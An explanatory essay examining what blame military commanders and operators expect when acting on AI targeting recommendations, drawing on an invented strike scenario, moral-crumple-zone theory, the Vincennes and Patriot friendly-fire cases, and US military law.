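# Commanders' and operators' expectations of blame for AI-assisted military decisions

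## What expected blame is and why it matters for machine advice

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help choose targets. The software sorts drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence, marks a person or a building as a possible target and recommends a strike. A commander or operator then decides whether to carry it out. Journalists and researchers have described such systems in Israel's war in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. When a wrong recommendation leads to civilian deaths or lets an enemy unit escape, superiors, investigators and the press question the people who acted on it.

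*Expected blame* is what a person thinks will happen to them if a decision turns out badly, such as censure, discipline, prosecution, a lost promotion or disgrace. This belief can be mistaken in either direction. An officer may dread a court martial that no prosecutor would bring, or feel safe when an inquiry is certain. Either way, the officer has only this belief to go on when the machine's recommendation arrives, so it may affect whether they follow the recommendation.

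### One recommendation, four outcomes

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A targeting officer, a captain in a brigade headquarters, receives a software recommendation to strike a two-storey building at the edge of a town. The software has classified the building as an enemy command post based on phone traffic and vehicle movements. Her only evidence against the recommendation is a drone operator's log entry from that morning, which records a family carrying bedding through the front door. She has about four minutes to approve or reject the strike before the aircraft overhead must return to base. The brigade commander, a colonel, authorised the software two weeks earlier.

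The four minutes are plausible. Oliverio (2026) reported a warning from a September hearing in Washington that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate.

Her choice and the truth about the building combine in four ways. "Right" and "wrong" here describe her decision, not the machine's.

| | The building is a command post | The building is a family home |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows the recommendation** | Followed and right: the strike destroys the post. | Followed and wrong: the strike kills the family. |
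| **She overrides it** | Overrode and wrong: the post survives and directs an attack that kills soldiers. | Overrode and right: the family lives. |

These outcomes leave different evidence. If she followed the machine's advice and was wrong, any investigator can find bodies, photographs and a log entry. If she overrode it and was wrong, there is a record of the correct advice she rejected. If she overrode it and was right, there may be no evidence at all, because nobody strikes the building or goes to look.

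*Deference* is accepting a machine's recommendation, especially against one's own evidence or without checking, and an *override* is deciding against it. Neither is a mistake in itself. Suppose the software is right about nine such buildings in ten, and an entry like the one in the log is four times as likely for a family home as for a command post. The odds of a command post then fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 69 per cent. A captain who still thinks the machine is probably right has weighed the evidence correctly, though whether 69 per cent is enough to drop a bomb is a separate, legal question. If the entry were twelve times as likely for a home, the odds would be 9:12, and the building would more probably be a home. A captain who still believed the machine would then show *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants.

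Writers on military AI often use the term more loosely. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* applies it to users who accept a recommendation even when other evidence suggests the system may be wrong. By that definition, the captain at 69 per cent would also count as biased, although she has made no error of reasoning. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two errors that over-reliance produces. A commission error is following the machine despite contrary evidence, which is the error the captain risks. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when nobody in the headquarters looks at a building that the software never listed.

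### Blame, accountability, liability and felt responsibility

Calling an officer "responsible" for a strike can mean several things. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Legal liability* is exposure to a sanction under current law, whether or not the person knows that law. *Felt responsibility* is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, whatever others think. Expected blame differs from all three, and in the captain's case any one of the four can change while the others stay the same.

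Suppose the captain follows the recommendation and kills the family. If a false rumour had gone round the headquarters before the strike that the army had dismissed an officer for a similar error, her expected blame would have risen and nothing else would have changed. If instead the colonel had ordered officers to defend each approval to him in writing, and the captain thought he would treat errors no differently as a result, her accountability would have grown while her expectation of punishment stayed the same. If legislators at home had lowered the degree of fault needed for a conviction and no one had told the brigade, her liability would have increased without her knowledge. Finally, if an inquiry clears her and closes the file, and a year later she sees a photograph of the children, she may regard the deaths as her own doing far more than before, although nobody can ask her for an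 explanation or punish her any longer.

People can also feel responsible for an error before any inquiry begins. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, and he authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. No AI was involved, and he had what looked like good grounds for the order, yet he did not blame his sources. His account is one man's memory seventeen years later, so it cannot show how common this reaction is, but it does show that a person can take responsibility for an error even when every input supported the decision.

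Whether someone *deserves* blame is a separate question. Devitt, who writes on human-AI teams in war, counts a person as morally blameworthy only if their faulty action caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and if they understood the situation, had the means to intervene and were free to decide. Someone whom others misinformed is not blameworthy unless their ignorance was their own fault. By this standard, the captain would have a good defence if the drone operator's log had never reached her. She might still expect the army to punish her, and she might be right.

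Devitt also reproduces a list of five kinds of responsibility from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: causal, moral, legal, role and virtue. Causal responsibility concerns which event produced another, role responsibility whose duty it was to act, and virtue responsibility how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The list is useful for describing where responsibility lies, but it leaves out the blame an operator expects, and she makes her next decision with that expectation in mind.

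### Advisers and weapons, operators and commanders

The captain's software is a *decision-support system*, which identifies, ranks or recommends options while a person makes the formal decision. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how errors in the two kinds of system lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it.

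With decision support, an investigator assigning blame can always point to a last human act, such as a captain's approval, and identify who gave it and when. With an autonomous weapon, the last human act is activation, which may happen hours before the weapon meets the target and without anyone having that target in mind.

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The American definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without the operator's input, even if a supervising operator can override it. A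 semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, so the line between the two categories depends on "target judgment", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

That line may move. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. The memorandum's "Accountability" clause says commanders remain responsible and accountable, but its obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so an officer in the captain's position would learn nothing from it about a wrong strike.

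How a unit uses a system can matter more than the system's category. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. They also warn that speed and automation bias can effectively turn decision support into an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever appears. The captain with four minutes and a queue of further recommendations is not far from that position. An investigator could not tell from her signature whether she had weighed the evidence.

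The colonel is exposed to blame for authorising the software two weeks earlier. He can fairly be asked about its test results, the training of his staff, the kinds of target he allowed and the time he gave people to check. The captain faces questions about one building and one log entry. If she follows the recommendation and kills the family, both have a decision to explain. If she overrides it and soldiers die, she faces most of the questions, since the colonel's system gave the correct answer. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be legally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish.

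Official and expert statements tend to hold both the colonel and the captain responsible without dividing the responsibility between them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must judge the lawfulness of attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute" and remain accountable for those judgements, which covers the colonel, the captain and the pilot. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) places ultimate responsibility on the human user as decision-maker, which points to the captain, although the engineers who build the AI also bear some. Australia is more specific than most about who is accountable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, forbids the transfer of accountability to a technology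 and demands a written record whenever one such officer hands accountability to another. This rule makes the colonel's position clear, but it is less help to a captain who wants to know what will happen to her if she follows advice that her superiors have approved.

### Nobody answers, or the nearest person does

Discussion of blame and military AI centers on two opposing worries. The first is that nobody will answer for the machine's errors. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems due although nobody can fairly be blamed. In the philosopher Robert Sparrow's well-known example, a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. If the commander could neither foresee nor control what the weapon did, it seems unfair to blame him, and there is no one else obvious to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the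 harm depended on a human decision to start the machine, so the person who pressed the button can still be blamed.

The other worry is that the person nearest the machine will be held responsible for an error they had no real chance to catch. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Devitt expects society to punish operators after incidents because it wants somebody to be accountable, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little scrutiny.

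Each worry implies something different about behaviour. If the captain believes that the software will get the blame, checking the log takes time and brings her no personal benefit, so she can approve without checking. Dobos and colleagues attribute this reasoning to pessimists about military AI, who fear that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame their technology. Soldiers can be careless in this way without ill will, as long as someone else bears the consequences of an error.

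If the captain believes that she will take the blame whatever the machine did, she has a strong reason to be careful, but her care may go towards protecting herself. She may choose the decision she can best defend afterwards, even when another is more likely to be right. This is defensive behaviour, and its direction depends on what inquiries in her headquarters punish. She is safer following the software if they punish officers for ignoring it, but safer overriding it if they punish civilian deaths above all, even when the evidence for a command post is strong. She may also spend two of her four minutes writing a justification.

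Avoiding guilt is different from avoiding punishment. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", an idea they take from Mary Cummings, in which people defer to a machine, often unconsciously, to spare themselves guilt or shame. A captain could do this while fully expecting a reprimand. Because she would be managing her own sense of responsibility, changing the disciplinary rules might not change her behaviour.

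Both worries can be true, of different people. The software company may never answer for the classification while the captain loses her career over it. The actual distribution of blame affects what she does in those four minutes only to the extent that she knows it. If she expects to face a court, she will act accordingly, even if the law leaves a gap.

### What researchers have asked

Most research on military users and AI measures their trust in the systems or support for using them. Little of it asks what they think would happen to them after a mistake. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a survey experiment in October 2023 on what shapes officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, with participants from the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Brookings' *Trust but verify* also measured trust. Nearly 100 American officers each rated nine randomly generated descriptions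 of AI-enhanced military technology, for a total of more than 800 ratings. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military.

Trust is a poor measure of expected blame. The captain may trust the software completely and still override it because she fears she will be blamed if it fails. She may also distrust it but follow its advice because she can tell a board of inquiry that the system recommended it. Predictions of her behavior based only on a survey of her trust could be wrong in both cases.

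Experiments that record choices come closer to the decision itself but don't establish the motive. Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch filmed scenarios and click to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels imitating AI software. The researchers analysed whether the cadets made the correct choice, which doesn't show what the cadets thought would happen to an officer who shot the wrong person. A wrong click also killed nobody and put no career at risk.

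## How the person nearest the machine comes to carry the blame

A captain who expects to take the blame whatever her software did may have good reason to. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares an operator who is blamed for a system's failure to a car's crumple zone, the part that buckles in a crash to absorb the force. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's account the operator ends up protecting the technology's reputation.

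### Elish's argument

Before anything fails, designers, managers, regulators and software each determine part of what a system does, while a rule or job description names one person as the final authority. American aviation regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot may fly it for most of the journey. When a situation arises that the designers did not foresee, the operator has to step in with little time and poor information, and makes a mistake. Investigators or reporters then find "human error", by which they usually mean the operator's error and not the designer's.

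Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. For weeks, plant managers had put up with the clogged pipe that led to the accident because they did not want to shut the reactor down. A presidential commission criticised the management but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

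The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how certification can shift blame to the operator. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control as designed, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. By that standard, only the pilots had failed. Yet Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots were not blameless, because they had enough time and knowledge to recover.

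In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Devitt adds that a year earlier the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Devitt writes that the law held only the driver liable.

Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly publicised accident. Her cases are civilian, she chose them to illustrate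 an idea, and she studied mostly American public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often it occurs or ends in punishment.

The people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and teach its users to read the output share control over it, but they are easier to overlook than others who do. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a paper on AI advice about whether to go to war, argues that failures are commonly blamed on either "design faults" or "user error", and that neither phrase covers this group.

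### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and his superiors' comments.

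The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the aircraft at about 12,900 feet and climbing when the first missile was launched. The crew afterwards reported that it had been descending through 7,800 feet. An operator had labelled it an F-14 after leaving his identification equipment trained on Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airfield that the airliner had just taken off from. The equipment probably picked up the military signal of another aircraft on the ground there. Aegis could not correct him because it could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and its makers had never claimed that it could.

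The correct altitude was on the individual consoles, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not display it. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner was late. Fogarty calculated that the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The commanding officer of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

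Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. But he attributed the error to the crew's thinking, and believed that a junior operator, convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

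His superior, General George Crist, went further and faulted the officer who advised the captain on air threats, because a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure, which stays off an officer's record. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling it. He saw no culpability and doubted that a letter meant to be private could stay private after so much publicity. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed.

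The case fits Elish's account only in part. Crist had a point, since the officer could have checked and did not. But Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changes to the displays, so they also saw a design problem, which the early press coverage hardly mentioned. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and that some in Washington were suspicious of the leak's motive. In Elish's theory, publicity exposes the operator, but here it helped to get the only formal censure withdrawn, so the blame did not lead to punishment.

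### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy fighter that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier. A third Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The two friendly-fire shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the combat phase of the war, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

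In the Tornado's case, the machine wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery itself. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The battery therefore received no friendly signal from the aircraft. It was also operating on its own because of problems with its communications suite, so its soldiers had little outside help.

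The British minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules, and that no single cause was to blame. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's contributory factors in full, including the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, the routing of aircraft and the Tornado's own equipment. People well above the battery's crew had decided most of these matters. The press gave more attention to the soldiers. The Register (2004) described the findings as a "system error" against a background of inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology, though it added that they lacked equipment that could have helped them.

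American reviewers also looked beyond the crews. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), attributed a decline in operators' skill at tracking aircraft to twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board also found that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it.

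These findings concern causes and leave open whether the Army disciplined anyone. They support Elish's theory only in part. The first three steps (formal control, poor information and a failure) are present. The last step, blame falling on the operators, is mostly missing, because the official inquiries faulted doctrine, training and design at least as much as the soldiers. The board's remedy could still expose the next crew to more blame. If operators get a larger part in choosing targets without better information, they will be responsible for more decisions but no more likely to get them right.

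An operator who studied both disasters would also learn opposite lessons, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust their system's data and the Patriot crew would have done better to doubt theirs.

In 2015, an American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. Twelve of the sixteen personnel involved received sanctions such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Devitt treats this as a military crumple zone because nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that contributed to the attack. But the sanctions reached well beyond the person nearest the trigger, to a general as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground.

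### Approval in seconds

The captain in the brigade headquarters had four minutes. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists anonymously in 2024 that they sometimes spent only about twenty seconds on a target when using Lavender, software that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence.

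Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, treats this reporting as politically contested and uses it only to illustrate a wider pressure. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries about software that filters out the alternatives before a commander sees them. In the Patriot cases, he notes, the crews could see the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. A reviewer who sees one highlighted building has nothing to compare it with. An investigator could still ask the captain later why she had not picked another target or held off.

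Talbert proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. This would make the captain think and leave a record, which might prove that she had used her judgment or give an investigator evidence against her.

The Lavender reports cover only the first half of Elish's sequence, in which the approving officer has the formal power to refuse but almost no time to use it. They do not describe an inquiry that blamed such an officer, so they are not evidence of who would be blamed.

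### Cooked apples and moral scapegoats

Armed forces often explain civilian deaths by blaming individuals. Devitt, drawing on Neta Crawford's work, describes two familiar types: "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", capable people whose institution has put them in situations where they cannot make good decisions. Some take blame that belongs elsewhere. Others blame themselves and suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by what one did in war.

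Devitt sees two routes to moral injury. An operator may become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failure, or may watch a target so closely, and feel so connected to the person, that the killing violates the operator's own beliefs. Devitt calls the second being an extreme moral witness. The evidence for harm comes mostly from drone crews rather than from people who receive AI recommendations. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15 per cent of remote pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and stresses that most remote pilots suffer neither that nor moral injury.

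The chapter is conceptual, but it proposes interviewing operators about the points in a decision at which they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgment and capable of making the decision. Devitt hopes the answers may help predict how later reviews would assign responsibility. The interviews would ask about felt responsibility, but not about what operators think would happen to them after a mistake.

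Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) raise a similar worry about human control in *Who is controlling whom?* They argue that people who keep the final say over AI systems risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the systems' mistakes. They make this claim in an opinion paper and did not measure it, but they draw on two experiments that bear on parts of it.

The first tested whether people can tell when a machine is about to fail. Participants watched the opening moments of recorded landings in a lunar lander game, some flown by an AI and some by a human expert, and predicted whether each craft would land safely. Correct answers raised their expected payment. They were right about 68 per cent of the human landings and 58 per cent of the AI landings, against about 50 per cent for random guessing. They also took longer over the AI landings and did not notice that they had done worse on them. This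 supports the first step in Elish's sequence. A supervisor can have the power to intervene and wrongly believe that she knows when to use it.

In the second experiment, participants chose where to send a drone, under time pressure, in rescue and military scenarios. Options that might help more people were less likely to help anyone. Some participants made the choice after a recommendation from an AI system or a human expert, and others could veto a choice the AI or the expert had made. Their trust was about the same in both roles. They trusted the AI more than the human expert but considered it less morally responsible. A person who holds both views could follow the machine's advice and still think that a human must answer for the result. But the experiment did not measure the blame participants expected for themselves.

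Christen and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that the human decides first and the AI intervenes if it detects stress or a clear error. In their example, defenders must bring down a drone that is carrying a bomb towards a stadium. An AI picks a park as the crash site because few people are there, and a hurried supervisor approves without learning that a kindergarten is holding its garden party in it. They argue that if she had chosen first, she might have looked at who was in the park, and any blame would be fair. But that depends on her having time to look. An operator who hurriedly chooses another site and gives way when the AI objects is in much the same position as the supervisor.

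### When nobody deserves the blame

If nobody deserves blame for a machine's error, whoever is blamed is a scapegoat. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described such a responsibility gap for systems that adapt to their surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills unjustly, blame cannot fall on a commander who could neither foresee nor control the attack, or on the designers, because they built the machine to learn. Punishing the machine makes no sense either. Since someone must answer for unjust killings in war, Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use weapons likely to commit unjust killings for which nobody can be blamed.

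Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that gap. They compare a nearly autonomous weapon to a child soldier. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child and sent it to fight certainly are. They argue that responsibility for a robot's unjust killings likewise stays with those who deploy it, usually including senior officers and politicians. This places responsibility higher in the chain of command than a crumple zone, which keeps it at the bottom.

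Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in blameworthiness. An engineer who builds a bridge to a sound standard is not to blame if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. Weapons, they argue, need not be perfectly reliable either. A robot must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as technology allows. If it meets that standard and still kills a civilian, nobody is blameworthy, provided that everyone involved did their part. Critics could reply that the standard is hard to apply, and Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question whether robots would be safer for civilians than human soldiers.

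Their argument also suggests why an inquiry might turn to the operator, since one failure may not show whether a system is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller compare a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. A single hallucinating patient does not show how often the drug causes them. An inquiry into one strike has the same difficulty judging the captain's software, which may have made no more errors than its buyers accepted. The captain's conduct is much easier to examine because there is a log entry, a signature and a time.

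A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can therefore both exist in one event, since a gap concerns who deserves blame and a crumple zone concerns who receives it. Elish connects the two when she describes operators as absorbing responsibility where such gaps arise. Suppose the software met an acceptable standard, the drone operator's log never reached the captain, and everyone else did their job. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, nobody would be to blame for the family's deaths, but an inquiry could still fault the officer who signed.

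Neither military case is a clear example of this. On the Vincennes the system's data were right, so there was no machine error to answer for. The Patriot did make an error, but officials had long known about its identification problem and left it unfixed. That looks more like a failure by people far from the battery than a gap, and Simpson and Müller would look for the responsible parties among those people.

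## Who answers for a wrong strike under present law and discipline

If the captain approves the strike and it kills the family, prosecutors can charge her with a crime, her commander can punish a minor offence without a trial, and a general can put a reprimand in her file or remove her from her post. Each response depends on a different finding about what she knew and how careful she was. If she made an honest mistake, she will usually avoid a criminal conviction but may still lose her career.

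### What the authorities would have to prove

A strike can break the laws of war without anyone having committed a war crime. An attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out. If it does not, the state has broken the law and may owe compensation. An individual is guilty of a war crime only if the violation is serious and they acted with criminal intent.

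Lawyers disagree about what counts as intent, Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* The ICRC and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia include recklessness. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town without meaning to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. The US military generally requires a deliberate act. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that this narrower reading would not protect Americans from international responsibility.

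Suppose the captain read the drone operator's log, lowered her estimate of the chance that the building was a command post to 69 per cent, and approved the strike. She did not mean to kill a family, so on the American reading she committed no war crime. On the broader reading, a prosecutor could argue that a 31 per cent chance of bombing a home was far too high and that she knew it. If the log never reached her and the software showed no uncertainty, the charge would probably fail on both readings, because she would honestly have believed the building was a command post. Her colonel's authorisation of the software would help to show that.

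If the captain were American, she would probably not face a war crimes charge. The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the criminal law of the US armed forces, lists no war crimes, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, compares this to forcing "a square peg through a round hole". Dereliction of duty would fit more easily because it covers negligent failure to perform a duty. If standing orders required her to read the log and she did not open it, the software's recommendation would be a weak excuse.

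| Procedure | State of mind required | Effect of an honest mistake based on the software |
|---|---|---|
| War crime, American reading | Intent | Normally a complete defence |
| War crime, broader reading | Intent or recklessness | A defence unless she knowingly took an unjustifiable risk |
| Involuntary manslaughter (UCMJ) | Culpable negligence, which is worse than ordinary carelessness | Usually a defence |
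| Dereliction of duty (UCMJ) | Wilful or negligent failure to perform a duty | No defence if she skipped a required check |
| Command responsibility | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | Usually leaves no crime for the colonel to answer for |
| Reprimand or loss of command | No fixed requirement | May reduce the penalty |

Procedures that do not involve a court are also easier to use. An Army administrative inquiry needs only the greater weight of the evidence, not the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a court martial requires. A reprimand in an officer's permanent file can block promotion. A senior commander who loses confidence in a subordinate commander's judgment can remove him without proving any offence.

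Punishment for mistaken American strikes has varied. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because CIA officers, working from outdated maps, had picked the wrong building. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the military imposed administrative sanctions but brought no criminal charges. It found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The United States called the strike a "tragic mistake", according to Lawfare.

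### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Command responsibility may offer a way to hold the colonel liable. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a military commander is liable if forces under his effective control commit crimes, he knew or should have known of them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or to have them investigated and punished.

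Some writers propose applying the doctrine of command responsibility by treating the AI system as the subordinate. It still makes sense to ask whether a commander did enough to prevent harm, because he can limit what the software does, switch it off or forbid its use near towns. But software has no intentions, so it cannot commit the crime for which he would be answerable. He cannot punish it either. He can withdraw or correct it, though that is closer to repairing faulty equipment than to disciplining a soldier.

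The colonel may also know too little to prevent a wrong strike. A commander who hears that a platoon has been beating prisoners knows what to stop, but the colonel may know only that the software is wrong about one building in ten, not which one. The "should have known" requirement assumes that a competent supervisor would notice trouble, yet in the lunar lander experiment by Christen and colleagues, people predicted an AI pilot's failures poorly and did not realise their predictions were poor.

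The captain, unlike the software, is a subordinate. But if she made an honest mistake, she committed no crime that the colonel could answer for under command responsibility. A convincing error by the software could therefore protect them both. The colonel would be more exposed if he had ignored reports that the software mistook homes for command posts, or had known that she approved every recommendation without reading it. In the first case, prosecutors could look at his own recklessness or neglect in authorising the system, without relying on command responsibility.

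Outside the criminal courts, the US Army makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. This rule is much broader than the criminal one. It applies even when no subordinate has committed a crime, and a general could rely on it to relieve the colonel of command.

### Whether the gap is inevitable

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that nobody will be criminally responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but points out that this already happens with human soldiers. A soldier commits no crime if he destroys a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that this is a reason for concern about autonomous weapons only if they make such cases more common. He expects them to identify targets better than people do, which would make such cases rarer.

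Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but argues that it is not inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will and the belief that war will always involve some mistakes. Following Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The targeting staff think the commander pushed them into a low casualty estimate, and the commander thinks he relied on a sound one. When officials call the result a "mistake", they may be hiding a failure that the organisation could have predicted. Bo expects AI to make this worse by adding another layer of decisions.

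She also objects to the comparison. Armed forces mostly use AI together with people, so an error may not come from either alone. An officer who has seconds to check a target may make what Jonathan Kwik calls a forced error, one that earlier choices in the system made inevitable. Good statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, and an accuracy rate from test data may not hold in a new battle.

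This weakens Heller's forecast more than his test. If AI-assisted forces did kill fewer civilians by mistake, there would be fewer deaths that no one answers for, even if no more people stood trial. Bo's strongest point is that an army could meet Heller's test and still fail to correct an avoidable cause of death.

When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. She expects future cases to focus less on direct attacks and more on failures to supervise, and on whether the user could foresee the risk. Courts would also have to decide who carried out the attack, and whether an opaque system's error can be traced to anyone's act. She fears that courts may blame operators, as often happens after aviation accidents, or accept that nobody is responsible.

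### What American policy asks of commanders and operators

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires these systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every engagement. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive and kept commanders responsible and accountable.

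The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not count software that only recommends targets, like the captain's, as a weapon, although such software may help choose a weapon's targets. The general law still applies to the captain. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target covers the whole targeting process, including the stages that use decision-support software.

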